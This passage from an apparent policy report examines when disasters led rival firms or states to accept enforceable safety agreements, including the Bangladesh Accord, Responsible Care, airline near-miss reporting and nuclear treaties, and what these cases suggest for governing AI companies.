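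Defenders of the Accord can reply that Bangladeshi government inspectors had not kept workers out of Rana Plaza, and that factory owners had great influence in national politics. The sustainability council is a partial concession to the owners, who hold a third of the votes on its board. That could weaken inspections, but the unions can still hold foreign brands to their contract. Buyers are also free to choose their suppliers, although an agreement among rivals to refuse the same supplier can raise competition law questions.

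### Enforcement before anyone is hurt

A contract is of little use if everyone entitled to enforce it would rather overlook a breach. The unions in Bangladesh had reason to enforce theirs, because their members were at risk and they neither competed with the brands nor shared their costs. CRISTAL's members were rivals, but each stood to lose money if another did not pay. The Alliance's members had less reason to pursue one another, because a company that complained about a rival's suppliers might attract attention to its own.

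The Accord's arbitration clause bound the brands, which had signed the contract and had assets that courts could reach. The factories had signed nothing, but the trade clause bound them through the threat of lost orders. Oil companies similarly used charter terms to influence shipowners who might never have joined otherwise. This arrangement works only if the signatories together control much of the market, because a factory with plenty of other customers could do without the signatories' orders.

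The fixed terms probably made the contracts easier to sign. A brand that would have refused a permanent obligation could accept five years, and the members of CRISTAL could see what the first years cost before committing to more. But the parties have to renegotiate at each expiry, when the original disaster is further in the past. The Accord's unions had to threaten to leave in 2021, and by then they had years of inspection results to show what the brands would be abandoning.

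Such contracts would be harder to start after a near-miss, which leaves no clean-up bills or bereaved families. But PVH and Tchibo had accepted the earlier draft before the collapse, which suggests that smaller accidents can persuade a few firms, but not enough.

These contracts can apply even when no disaster occurs. The unions did not have to wait for another building to collapse before bringing their cases over late repairs. By the 1990s CRISTAL also paid for measures to remove a "grave and imminent danger" of a spill, whether or not any oil later escaped. The oil companies could therefore have to contribute to the cost of pulling a drifting tanker away from the rocks.

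## Comparisons across cases: when an incident led to an agreement and when it did not

The Torrey Canyon and Rana Plaza disasters led rival firms to sign enforceable contracts, but many equally frightening incidents led to no agreement. Several researchers have compared cases to find out why. Most wanted lessons for governing AI, which influenced the cases they chose.

### Accidents that produced no treaty

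An essay on AI "warning shots" compares Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and Covid-19. These cases are well documented, come up often in debates about AI, and led to different amounts of cooperation. The essay concludes that a frightening event is more likely to produce an international agreement under five conditions: an existing institution can bring states together and draft a text, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, the main governments' interests align, and someone has a workable solution ready.

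Three Mile Island met few of these conditions. It harmed no other country, and the faults it exposed were in American training and regulation, which Americans could correct themselves. Other governments sent observers and reviewed their own rules. The IAEA began sending teams to review reactors in 1982, but only to countries that invited them. The lasting result was INPO, an institute that American operators set up themselves.

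Fukushima is harder to explain. The March 2011 accident received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, the IAEA had far more experience than in 1986, and it was clear that a tsunami had knocked out the plant's power supply. That June the agency's head, Yukiya Amano, proposed that international experts check about one in ten of the world's reactors, chosen at random. In September the member states instead adopted an action plan that left such reviews voluntary. Some states, including Germany and France, wanted more, but others, including the United States and India, wanted safety to remain a national responsibility.

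The five conditions suggest an explanation. The wind carried most of the fallout over the Pacific, so no neighbour suffered as Sweden or Poland had in 1986, and the treaties on notification and assistance already existed. This explanation is plausible, but a missing condition is easy to find once the outcome is known.

Covid-19 did enormous harm in almost every country, and the World Health Organization already existed, but states still needed more than three years to negotiate the Pandemic Agreement of 2025. The agreement has no means of enforcement, the United States stayed out, and the negotiators postponed the rules on sharing pathogen samples. Governments also disagreed about where the virus had come from, which made it easier to blame one another than to cooperate.

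*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a report for the London think tank Chatham House, compares three crises that differed in their global impact and in how governments responded: the pandemic, the financial crisis of 2007–08 and the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017. The financial crisis hit all the major economies at once, and governments could act through central banks, finance ministries and the G20. They later agreed stricter rules on how much capital banks must hold. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganised its defences, but little changed internationally because no international body was responsible for dealing with such attacks.

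Chatham House concludes that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if, among other things, it harms all the major powers equally. Chernobyl hurt the Soviet Union and its neighbours far more than the United States, yet both superpowers signed the conventions that followed. The 1963 test ban does not meet the warning-shot essay's condition about institutions, since envoys of three governments settled it in Moscow without an international agency. The conditions in both studies probably help, but states have reached agreements without some of them.

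### The Baruch Plan

States also failed to agree after the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. These were acts of war, not accidents, but they made the danger clear. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or control every dangerous stage of the nuclear industry, starting with the mines. Under his plan, no state could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

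The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted the opposite order, with a ban on the bomb and the destruction of existing weapons before any system of control. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

The Baruch Plan would have required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and stop its own nuclear work while the United States was the only country with bombs. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sophia Hatz's review of 43 studies, cites one study that blames the plan's failure on this inequality, because Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Another study it cites also blames the growing hostility between the two countries, excessive secrecy and American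 domestic politics. Stalin already had a bomb programme under way and might have refused any plan.

By 1963 each superpower could destroy the other, and neither had to give up a decisive advantage to stop testing nuclear weapons in the open air. The Baruch Plan offered a detailed solution to a clear danger, but it would have required the Soviet Union to accept its weaker position before the United States gave anything up. A firm that is behind in a race may object to a pause for the same reason.

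### Scientists who stopped their own experiments

Molecular biologists restricted their own research even though no accident had prompted them to. They had learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a common gut bacterium. Colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and other leading scientists called for a worldwide pause on the riskiest experiments.

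Berg later wrote that academic and industrial laboratories everywhere observed the pause, according to the RAND study *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024). Berg had led the effort and was not a neutral witness, but historians generally agree with him. In February 1975 about 140 people, including lawyers, journalists and five Soviet scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They decided that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the risk, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health then made similar rules a condition of its grants. This turned a voluntary pledge into a binding commitment for scientists with federal money, but not for companies that paid for their own research.

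The pause lasted only about seven months, and its participants gave up little because few of them had products to sell. Genentech, one of the first companies to use the technique commercially, opened in 1976. The field was also small. Loke's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* quotes the astronomer Martin Rees's view that a voluntary consensus would be much harder to reach in today's larger and more commercial field. Even then, the consensus did not have to be unanimous. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, was among those who voted against the recommendations.

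A later attempt at restraint failed. From 2015, scientists called for a pause on making heritable changes to human embryos. In 2018, a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first children from edited embryos. Other researchers had known of his work and had not stopped him. A Chinese court later sent him to prison for three years. When scientists proposed a new moratorium in 2019, several leading figures called it unhelpful. Vermeer attributes the lack of agreement partly to ethics, which mattered more in this debate than it had at Asilomar. Most of the biologists in the 1970s had at least agreed on which dangers they feared.

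Loke compared Asilomar with five other attempts at self-governance. He began with 20 possible cases, spent an hour or two on each, and scored them on whether private actors led the effort, whether it protected outsiders, and whether it concerned a technology. He judged Asilomar and the physicist Leo Szilard's 1939–40 campaign the most successful. Szilard tried to keep research on nuclear fission unpublished so that German scientists could not read it. The other four cases involved biology journals, synthetic biologists, DNA makers, and nanotechnology.

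Five things seemed to help: a prominent risk, the threat of regulation, a small field, support from gatekeepers such as journals, and support from respected scientists. Loke presents them as making self-governance more likely to occur. But somebody attempted self-governance in all six cases, so the comparison can only suggest why some attempts went further than others. The scores for success are also open to dispute, because *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* summarises a more detailed study of Szilard that found his success was limited or ambiguous.

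### The companies that make DNA

One of Loke's cases involved commercial rivals, the companies that make DNA to order for laboratories. In 2006, journalists at The Guardian bought a short piece of smallpox DNA by post. The piece was harmless by itself, but the purchase showed that sellers did not always check what they were making.

In 2009 five of the largest companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed to compare each ordered gene with a database of dangerous organisms, check who the customer was, and refuse suspicious orders. A second group of companies, based mainly in Germany, published a similar code that year. Loke reports that four firms controlled 80% of the market and that large drug companies, which were important customers, pressed them to screen orders. The oil companies had similarly used their position as customers to require tanker owners to join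 TOVALOP. The US government's guidance on screening, published in 2010, was weaker than either private standard.

The agreement had several gaps. Companies outside it could sell DNA without the expense of screening, and the consortium could do little to stop them. The agreement did not require members to screen pieces shorter than 200 DNA letters, so a customer could order short pieces and join them together. Laboratories can now also buy machines that make DNA on the premises. In 2024 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that they had ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers and received them from 36.

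The companies were still using the procedure at the start of 2026, long after the newspaper's purchase, and the consortium had gained many members. But screening remained largely voluntary in the United States. A 2024 federal policy would have required researchers with government grants to buy only from suppliers that screened, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. Without such a rule, a supplier that skips the checks can still charge less, as in the five-firm example.

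### How airlines learned from one another's near-misses

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake about six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's had heard nothing. A warning later failed to spread in the nuclear industry too, when news of the stuck valve at Davis-Besse did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island.

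In 1976 the United States opened a reporting system for the whole aviation industry. Pilots had been reluctant to confess mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could take away their licences, so NASA ran the system. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* notes that individual reports stay confidential while the database and its bulletins are open to every pilot. INPO, by contrast, does not publish its grades.

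After several fatal crashes in 1996, airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA went further and formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which studies accident data and agrees on improvements that its members then adopt voluntarily. The team aimed to reduce the risk of dying on a commercial flight in the United States by 80% within ten years, and reported a fall of 83% by 2008. Better aircraft and navigation equipment also contributed. The Conversation's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* (2025) recommends the same approach to AI companies, including an understanding that they will not compete on safety.

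Sharing reports does not ensure that anyone acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators then found records of 85 very close encounters between helicopters and airliners there since late 2021. The FAA already had the data but had not moved the helicopter route.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) also takes civil aviation as a model, but warns that AI changes quickly and that people disagree more about what to measure in AI than about whether an aircraft is fit to fly. This is a bigger problem for formal safety tests than for near-miss reports, because a developer can describe how its safeguards failed before anyone agrees on how to measure safety.

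### Why success stories can mislead

Simpson and colleagues chose to study aviation and nuclear power because industry bodies had been key to improving safety in both. They draw four lessons from each industry for AI companies and regulators. Studying successful cases is a sensible way to learn how such bodies work, but it cannot show how often they succeed, because it leaves out industries whose safety bodies achieved little.

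The same problem affects any attempt to prove that incidents cause agreements by looking only at agreements. Suppose a researcher divides the history of several dangerous industries into 200 periods of two years each. Ten of the periods end in a safety agreement, and eight of those ten included a frightening incident. A study of the ten agreements would find that 80% followed an incident, which sounds like strong evidence. But the full record might look like this:

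| | Agreement | No agreement | Share with an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periods with an incident | 8 | 152 | 5% |
| Periods without an incident | 2 | 38 | 5% |

Agreements were equally likely in periods with and without an incident. Most agreements followed an incident only because most periods had one. The researcher would have needed data on the other 190 periods to discover this.

Real incidents that led to no agreement are easy to find. In November 1979 a training tape loaded into a computer at the American air defence headquarters falsely showed Soviet missiles approaching. The press reported the error within days. Two months later President Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on SALT II, a treaty to limit nuclear weapons, because the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, and the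 public did not learn of it until the 1990s. Near-misses that governments keep secret rarely produce agreements, and they are also the ones researchers are most likely to miss.

The warning-shot essay partly avoids this problem by including Three Mile Island and Covid-19. But its four cases are too few for its five conditions, which allow 32 combinations if each is either present or absent. Chernobyl and the ozone hole both had proposals already drafted and an international body to convene states, so nobody can tell from these cases which condition mattered more.

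Studying only successful negotiations can also distort conclusions about what a treaty should contain. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) examined five international arrangements for technologies with both civilian and military uses: the IAEA, the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear weapons, the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, and the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports. They described each one's purpose, powers, governance and at least one case of suspected cheating, and concluded that strong verification is essential.

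The Biological Weapons Convention is their best evidence. It took effect in 1975 without inspections, and the Soviet Union, one of its sponsors, ran a secret weapons programme that employed more than 50,000 people. The outside world learned the scale of the programme only when scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. But states also broke agreements that provided for inspections. An opposition group, not the IAEA, exposed Iran's hidden nuclear sites in 2002. Inspectors then confirmed the breach, which gave the Security Council grounds for sanctions. Syria went on using chemical weapons after it joined the convention against them in 2013, and Russia used its Security Council veto to protect Syria.

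The five arrangements compared here all exist, so the comparison leaves out agreements that were never reached because of demands for inspection. Such demands blocked a ban on all nuclear tests for years and were one reason the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan. Verification may make an agreement more effective but also make rivals less likely to sign it, and a comparison of signed agreements can show only the first effect.

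### Whether nuclear history applies to AI

Critics of the comparison between nuclear technology and AI point out that a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can weigh and count, while software is much harder to detect from outside and anyone who obtains a finished AI model can copy it. Nuclear material is also concentrated at a limited number of known sites, and governments built and owned the first bombs, whereas private companies lead the development of AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* lists further objections: AI has uses throughout the economy, develops faster than institutions can respond, and has not produced the agreement among governments about its dangers that the bomb did after Hiroshima.

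Defenders answer that AI also depends on something countable. Training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a register of chips, checks on who buys them, and hardware that limits how much calculation a cluster can perform. Developers would have to stop training a model when they reached an international limit, perhaps 10²⁵ operations at first. The paper takes the IAEA and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as models, and acknowledges that some of the hardware is not ready.

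A fixed limit would weaken with time. If better methods halved the computation needed to reach a given ability each year, after three years a developer could stay within the limit and still build a model that would originally have needed eight times the limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts revise the limit regularly, much as the parties to the Montreal Protocol tighten theirs. Controlling chips also has other disadvantages compared with controlling uranium. Hidden chips would be harder for inspectors to detect because they are not radioactive, and controls on chips do little once somebody has released a trained model.

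Vermeer takes a position between the two sides. He compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, because influential people have proposed each as a model and the four differ from one another. He argues that controls like those on nuclear material could work if dangerous AI continues to need large resources and physical equipment that governments can monitor. If dangerous AI becomes cheap, the rules for genetic engineering would be a better guide. He cites encryption as a warning because the American government tried to stop the spread of software through export controls and failed.

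Hatz defends the comparison on different grounds, arguing that researchers can learn from nuclear history even where a policy would not transfer, because failures such as the Baruch Plan show what to avoid. Her argument is reasonable, but it makes the analogy hard to refute, since a good match and a bad one would both count as useful.

The critics' objections apply mainly to treaties on weapons. The American companies that founded INPO were mostly private, and their agreement depended on a shared reputation, a common insurer and a regulator that could close a plant, not on counting uranium. An AI company could be in a similar position even if nobody could count its chips, provided an insurer or a regulator had comparable power over it.

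## Statistical studies of whether members behaved better

Every American reactor operator joined INPO, but many American chemical companies stayed out of the programme their industry adopted after the Bhopal disaster. Both members and non-members had to report their toxic emissions and serious accidents to the government, so economists could check whether members did better.

### What chemical companies promised

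In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked poisonous gas that killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, and the accident damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* was the first large statistical study of the industry's response. It reports that the share of the public with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant could tell one company from another.

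Canadian companies began the Responsible Care programme in the mid-1980s. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop report that the chemical industries of 45 countries had versions of it by 2000. The main American trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted it in 1988 and required every member to take part.

Members accepted ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices but did not specify what results firms had to achieve. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying how much, and King and Lenox remark that a firm could comply by using less office paper. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment.

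The association could expel a firm that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox published their study in 2000. Instead, it offered help to slow members. One of its board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

### Dirtier members and slower progress

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each plant's emissions from its number of workers and its branch of the industry, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

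Members were larger and better known than outsiders, and they also polluted more than similar firms. This is consistent with the adverse selection that Prakash and Potoski expected where enforcement is weak, but the trade association was more than a century old when it adopted Responsible Care, so most of the first participants had not joined for the programme. The firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 are better evidence, and they too were dirtier than the firms that stayed out. But the firms that left were also dirtier, and King and Lenox found no sign that dirty firms were rushing to join or that clean ones were leaving.

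After 1990 members also improved more slowly than non-members. Compared with the late 1980s, the average yearly rate of improvement in emissions rose by about 11 percentage points among firms outside the programme, but by only about two among members. One possible explanation is that the programme drew critics' attention to the firms outside it. King and Lenox suggest that it may have done more to improve outsiders' conduct than members'.

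Their evidence that members fell behind is weaker than their evidence that members did no better. When they compared each firm only with itself, before and after it joined or left, the difference in the years after 1990 was no longer statistically significant. Few firms joined or left, so this test relied on little data. Members may also have appeared to pollute more because they reported their emissions more carefully.

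### Separating the programme from the firms that chose it

Firms choose whether to join, and their reasons for joining may also affect how much they pollute. For example, a company that expects trouble cutting its emissions may join to learn from the others, and its slow progress would then look like the programme's fault. A company that was about to clean up may join for the publicity, and the programme would then get credit for cuts the company had already planned.

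Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias with instrumental variables. They looked for something that made a firm more likely to join but did not otherwise affect pollution at the plant they were studying. For example, if officials in New Jersey press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, joining adds less work for Dow because it must do some of that work anyway. Dow's plant in Louisiana then belongs to a member for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. The method compares such plants with similar plants whose owners had less reason to join.

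Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Emissions across the sample were falling by about 4% a year, so an increase of that size would have cancelled three to four years of progress. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, had found increases of 7–9% in some calculations and no clear effect in others. The estimated harm therefore depends heavily on the sample and the method, but neither version found that members on average cut their pollution more than outsiders.

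The method would also mislead if Dow responded to the pressure in New Jersey by moving its dirtiest work to Louisiana. Pollution in Louisiana would then rise because of the move, but Responsible Care would appear to have caused it.

### Fewer accidents, but how many fewer?

The same two economists reached a more favourable result on safety. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) followed 2,963 plants over the same years and counted 304 accidents that killed at least one worker or put at least three in hospital. The table gives the rates from their presentation of the results, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*

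| Plants | Accidents per 100 plants a year |
|---|---|
| Outsiders' plants, actual | 1.12 |
| Members' plants, actual | 1.59 |
| Members' plants, as the model predicts them | 1.32 |
| Members' plants, as the model predicts them without the programme | 4.31 |

Members had more accidents than outsiders, but in the model this is due to the kind of plant they ran. By the model's estimate, the programme prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, or 69% of those that would otherwise have happened. That would require members' plants to have been almost four times as dangerous as outsiders' to begin with. This is possible, since large plants handling dangerous chemicals had the most to gain from joining, but it is a lot to infer from indirect evidence. The estimate also met only the loosest of the usual thresholds for statistical significance.

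Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated a smaller reduction, of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year, using a simpler method that matched members' plants with outsiders' plants that had similar recorded characteristics. Members' plants had about 126 accidents over the whole period. The first estimate implies that the programme prevented about 240 more, while the matching estimate implies about 50. The smaller figure is more plausible, although matching cannot correct for unrecorded dangers. Even that reduction would have saved about $180 million a year in property damage.

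Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the difference between accidents and pollution by what each costs the firm. An explosion destroys the firm's plant and raises its insurance premiums, so the firm gains from preventing it. Managers can often do so by paying closer attention, and workers have a strong reason to help because their lives are at risk. Cutting emissions may require new equipment, much of the benefit goes to people living nearby, and many of the emissions were legal.

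Responsible Care may therefore have helped managers do what was already in their firm's interest. Regular meetings where chief executives reported to one another on safety could achieve that without penalties, but the meetings had little effect where compliance cost more than it saved.

### Compulsory certification

Critics had long complained that nobody outside the industry checked members' claims. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign group, telephoned 192 plants owned by members and asked nine questions about policies the programme required them to make public. Only 58% responded, and few of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by other companies in 1996, but when the group repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of the plants could or would provide the information, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna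 and Vidovic, 2014).

The association approved outside certification in June 2002. When the pollution findings drew attention that autumn, its spokesman replied that it had already modernised the programme (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005 every member had to hire an independent auditor and to renew its certificate every three years.

Third-party certification made no measurable difference in two studies that used difference-in-differences, the method Hausman applied to reactors. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no effect on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no effect on accidents at 1,136 plants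 over the same years.

The accident study could easily have missed a real improvement. It had about 10,000 yearly observations, so at the accident rates of the earlier sample it would have contained about 130 accidents. Splitting these between members and outsiders, before and after 2005, leaves about 30 in each of the four groups, and a count of 30 can vary by a third through chance. The emissions result is harder to dismiss because plants report emissions every year.

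The most likely explanation is that auditors certified only that a company had a system for setting goals and reviewing its progress, so a company with modest goals could still pass. Safety may also have had less room to improve by then. In their 2014 paper, Li and colleagues found that membership no longer reduced accidents between 1995 and 2010, perhaps because the rest of the industry had caught up.

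Andrew King later took a more favourable view of Responsible Care. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he cites a federal report that credited his research with helping the programme achieve its promise. He also argues that successful schemes need impartial evaluation and pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. Responsible Care had acquired impartial evaluation, but official pressure on its members may have been weaker than on other firms. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that the federal workplace safety regulator made fewer planned inspections at members' plants. Those inspections do not depend on a plant's current performance, so firms seem to have benefited from membership whether or not they had improved.

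### A randomised trial in Bangladesh

In *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, the economist Laura Boudreau avoided self-selection by choosing at random which factories faced stricter enforcement. After the Rana Plaza collapse, Bangladesh required factories to have safety committees of workers and managers. The Alliance, the group led by North American retailers, had promised to make its suppliers comply. Boudreau studied 84 factories, which employed nearly 92,000 people. In 2017–18, 29 of the Alliance's brands enforced the committee rule at half of the factories and left the other half until later.

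The chosen factories received a little training for committee members, followed by six months of compulsory reports, telephone calls and visits. Their committees met more often and assessed more risks. Compliance with the law rose by 0.22 standard deviations, enough to move a median factory to about the 59th percentile. A score based mainly on an independent safety checklist rose by 0.16 standard deviations, enough to move it to about the 56th. At the 62 factories with usable clinic records, the share of workers seeking medical care fell by 15–16%.

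These gains were small, but they did not reduce wages, jobs or productivity. Compliance was still higher at the last visit, nine or ten months after the trial began, but the difference in the safety score was no longer statistically significant. Nearly all the benefit went to factories that were already well managed. This fits Chayes and Chayes's view that many promises are broken for lack of capacity. At badly managed factories, safety did not improve and workers became less satisfied with their jobs.

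The trial tested only closer supervision of one rule. It cannot measure what the Alliance achieved as a whole, because all 84 factories supplied Alliance brands and so already risked losing orders if they refused to repair their buildings.

Boudreau cites research by Amengual and Distelhorst that is more informative about the threat. They compared suppliers that narrowly failed Gap's labour audits with suppliers that narrowly passed. These factories should be alike in most respects, so later differences between them are probably due to the grade. Failing led factories to improve only when they also stood to lose orders. That fits the history of Responsible Care, whose members could be told they were performing badly and lose nothing.

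*The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2023) used national labour surveys to compare workers across the Bangladeshi garment industry with workers in other industries, before and after the Rana Plaza collapse. It found that working conditions in garment making improved considerably. This method covers workers whom a trial of 84 factories leaves out, but it captures the combined effect of everything that changed after the collapse. The Accord and the Alliance began their inspections in those years, the government raised the minimum wage for garment workers, and foreign buyers became wary of small subcontractors. The improvement therefore cannot all be attributed to the enforceable contract.

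### When safety makes the figures look worse

In Boudreau's trial, factories with stronger safety committees recorded slightly more injuries, mostly minor ones, although fewer of their workers went to the clinic. Recorded injuries probably rose because workers had become more willing to report them. Judged by the injury registers alone, the committees might have appeared to make factories less safe.

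Boudreau (2024), in the *Supplement to “Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law”*, explains that misreporting distorts a randomised trial only if the treatment changes how honest people are. If factories in both groups always hide a tenth of their injuries, the comparison is still valid. But safety schemes often change honesty. They may encourage staff to admit mistakes, as INPO does, or give managers a reason to conceal them. To guard against this, Boudreau relied most on hazards that her team could observe directly and least on the registers. Outsiders who score AI companies on their safety pledges have a similar problem if they must depend on what the companies choose to publish.

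### Rules that an inspector can check in port

Tankers allow an unusually clean comparison because the same owners obeyed one rule and ignored another. Crews used to fill empty cargo tanks with seawater for the return voyage, then pump the oily water into the sea before loading again. From 1954 governments limited these discharges by treaty. A later version of the rules capped the discharge on each voyage at one part in 15,000 of the tanker's cargo capacity, or 10 tonnes for a ship that carried 150,000 tonnes.

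In *Regime Design Matters* (1994), the political scientist Ronald Mitchell found that many captains ignored limits on discharging oil at sea. They emptied their tanks far from shore and often at night, so patrols could seldom trace a slick to a ship. Even when patrols did, the country where the ship was registered rarely prosecuted, and fines were low.

In the 1970s governments added rules that required large new tankers to have separate tanks for seawater, so that it never touched the oil. The tanks cost millions of dollars and took up space that could have held cargo, yet by the early 1990s almost every tanker required to have them did. An owner who wanted to break the rule had to find a shipyard to build the vessel, a classification society (a private body that certifies ships) to approve it and an insurer to cover it. Port officials could then inspect the ship and stop it from sailing.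 The clubs that insured tankers under TOVALOP had similar power over tanker owners.

High oil prices also gave owners a reason to waste less oil, which might explain why they adopted tank-cleaning methods that recovered some of it, but not why they installed separate tanks, which brought them no such return. Mitchell's comparison is persuasive because owners obeyed the more expensive rule rather than the cheaper one.

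A ship can carry required equipment that its crew doesn't use. Ships must have machinery to clean the oily waste from their engine rooms, for example, but some crews have fitted pipes to bypass the machinery. In 2016 Princess Cruise Lines agreed to pay $40 million in the United States after a newly hired engineer reported such a pipe. The requirement for separate ballast tanks is harder to evade because the tanks are part of the ship's structure.

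### Do treaties with enforcement work better?

For *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Steven Hoffman, Prativa Baral and colleagues gathered 224 studies of treaties and combined the results of the better ones. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. In other fields, including human rights, the environment and security, the average treaty had little measurable effect. Enforcement was the only design feature that seemed able to make treaties more effective.

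That agrees with Mitchell, and with Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, who expected demanding agreements to need stronger enforcement. But governments choose which treaties to join and how much enforcement to accept. If they accept penalties mainly where they already intend to comply, treaties with penalties will look more effective than they are. The synthesis cannot rule out this bias, because treaties are not assigned to countries at random.

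Comparing members with outsiders can also make an effective treaty look useless. The Montreal Protocol's trade measures gave countries outside it a reason to limit their own CFCs, and their progress would have narrowed the gap between them and the members. Almost every country soon joined, leaving few outsiders to compare. This kind of study is therefore poorly suited to measuring treaties that everyone joins or that influence everyone, which are among the most successful.

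### The disaster missing from the data

None of the 304 chemical accidents in Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's sample resembled Bhopal. Suppose the chance of such a disaster at any one plant were one in 100,000 each year. Their sample of about 24,000 plant-years would then have only about a 21% chance of containing at least one. If Responsible Care had halved or doubled this risk, the data would probably look the same. Boudreau likewise states that her trial was unsuitable for studying deaths and severe injuries.

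Researchers therefore count smaller accidents and hope that they share causes with large ones, as some do. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran looked separately at leaks, fires, explosions and breaches of safety rules covered by the codes, and their main model showed an even larger reduction in these than in accidents generally. But falls and cuts may have little to do with explosions. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. A panel led by James Baker, a former American secretary of state, later found that BP had taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its refineries were safe from such disasters.

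## How firms differ from states: competition law, new entrants and enforcement

After the Texas City explosion, a BP subsidiary pleaded guilty to breaking the Clean Air Act and paid a fine of $50 million. No court could convict or fine the Soviet Union after Chernobyl. Courts help firms make binding promises, but they can also forbid agreements between rivals. An agreement to slow down together is one of the kinds they are most likely to strike down.

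### Courts above the parties

Courts could enforce both CRISTAL and the Bangladesh Accord, and they can also supervise a firm for years. In September 2026 an American judge ordered a compliance monitor and a technical committee to oversee Google for six years because of its illegal monopoly in advertising technology. According to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), she also counted the private lawsuits pending against Google as a reason to expect it to comply.

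States can accept a court's jurisdiction and then ignore its rulings. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by backing rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours. The American government had already withdrawn from the case, and it vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. The European Coal and Steel Community had a working court, but its fines fell on steel firms, not governments.

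Courts therefore make commitment easier for firms, though they usually award money instead of ordering a firm to keep its promise. The harm from a rival's skipped safety test is hard to price, so the parties need to write a sum into the contract. American judges will enforce that sum if it is a fair estimate of the loss, but not if it looks like a punishment. In the five-firm example, they would probably enforce a payment of 4, because one skipped safeguard costs the other four firms an expected 4. Once the firms' fear had faded, the payment would have to exceed 7.2 to keep the rule working, and a court might well refuse to enforce a payment that large.

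### What the Sherman Act forbids

Firms that agree to restrict output risk prosecution, but governments can do so openly. OPEC's member states have done it for decades, and in 1981 an American appeals court upheld the dismissal of a trade union's antitrust suit against them.

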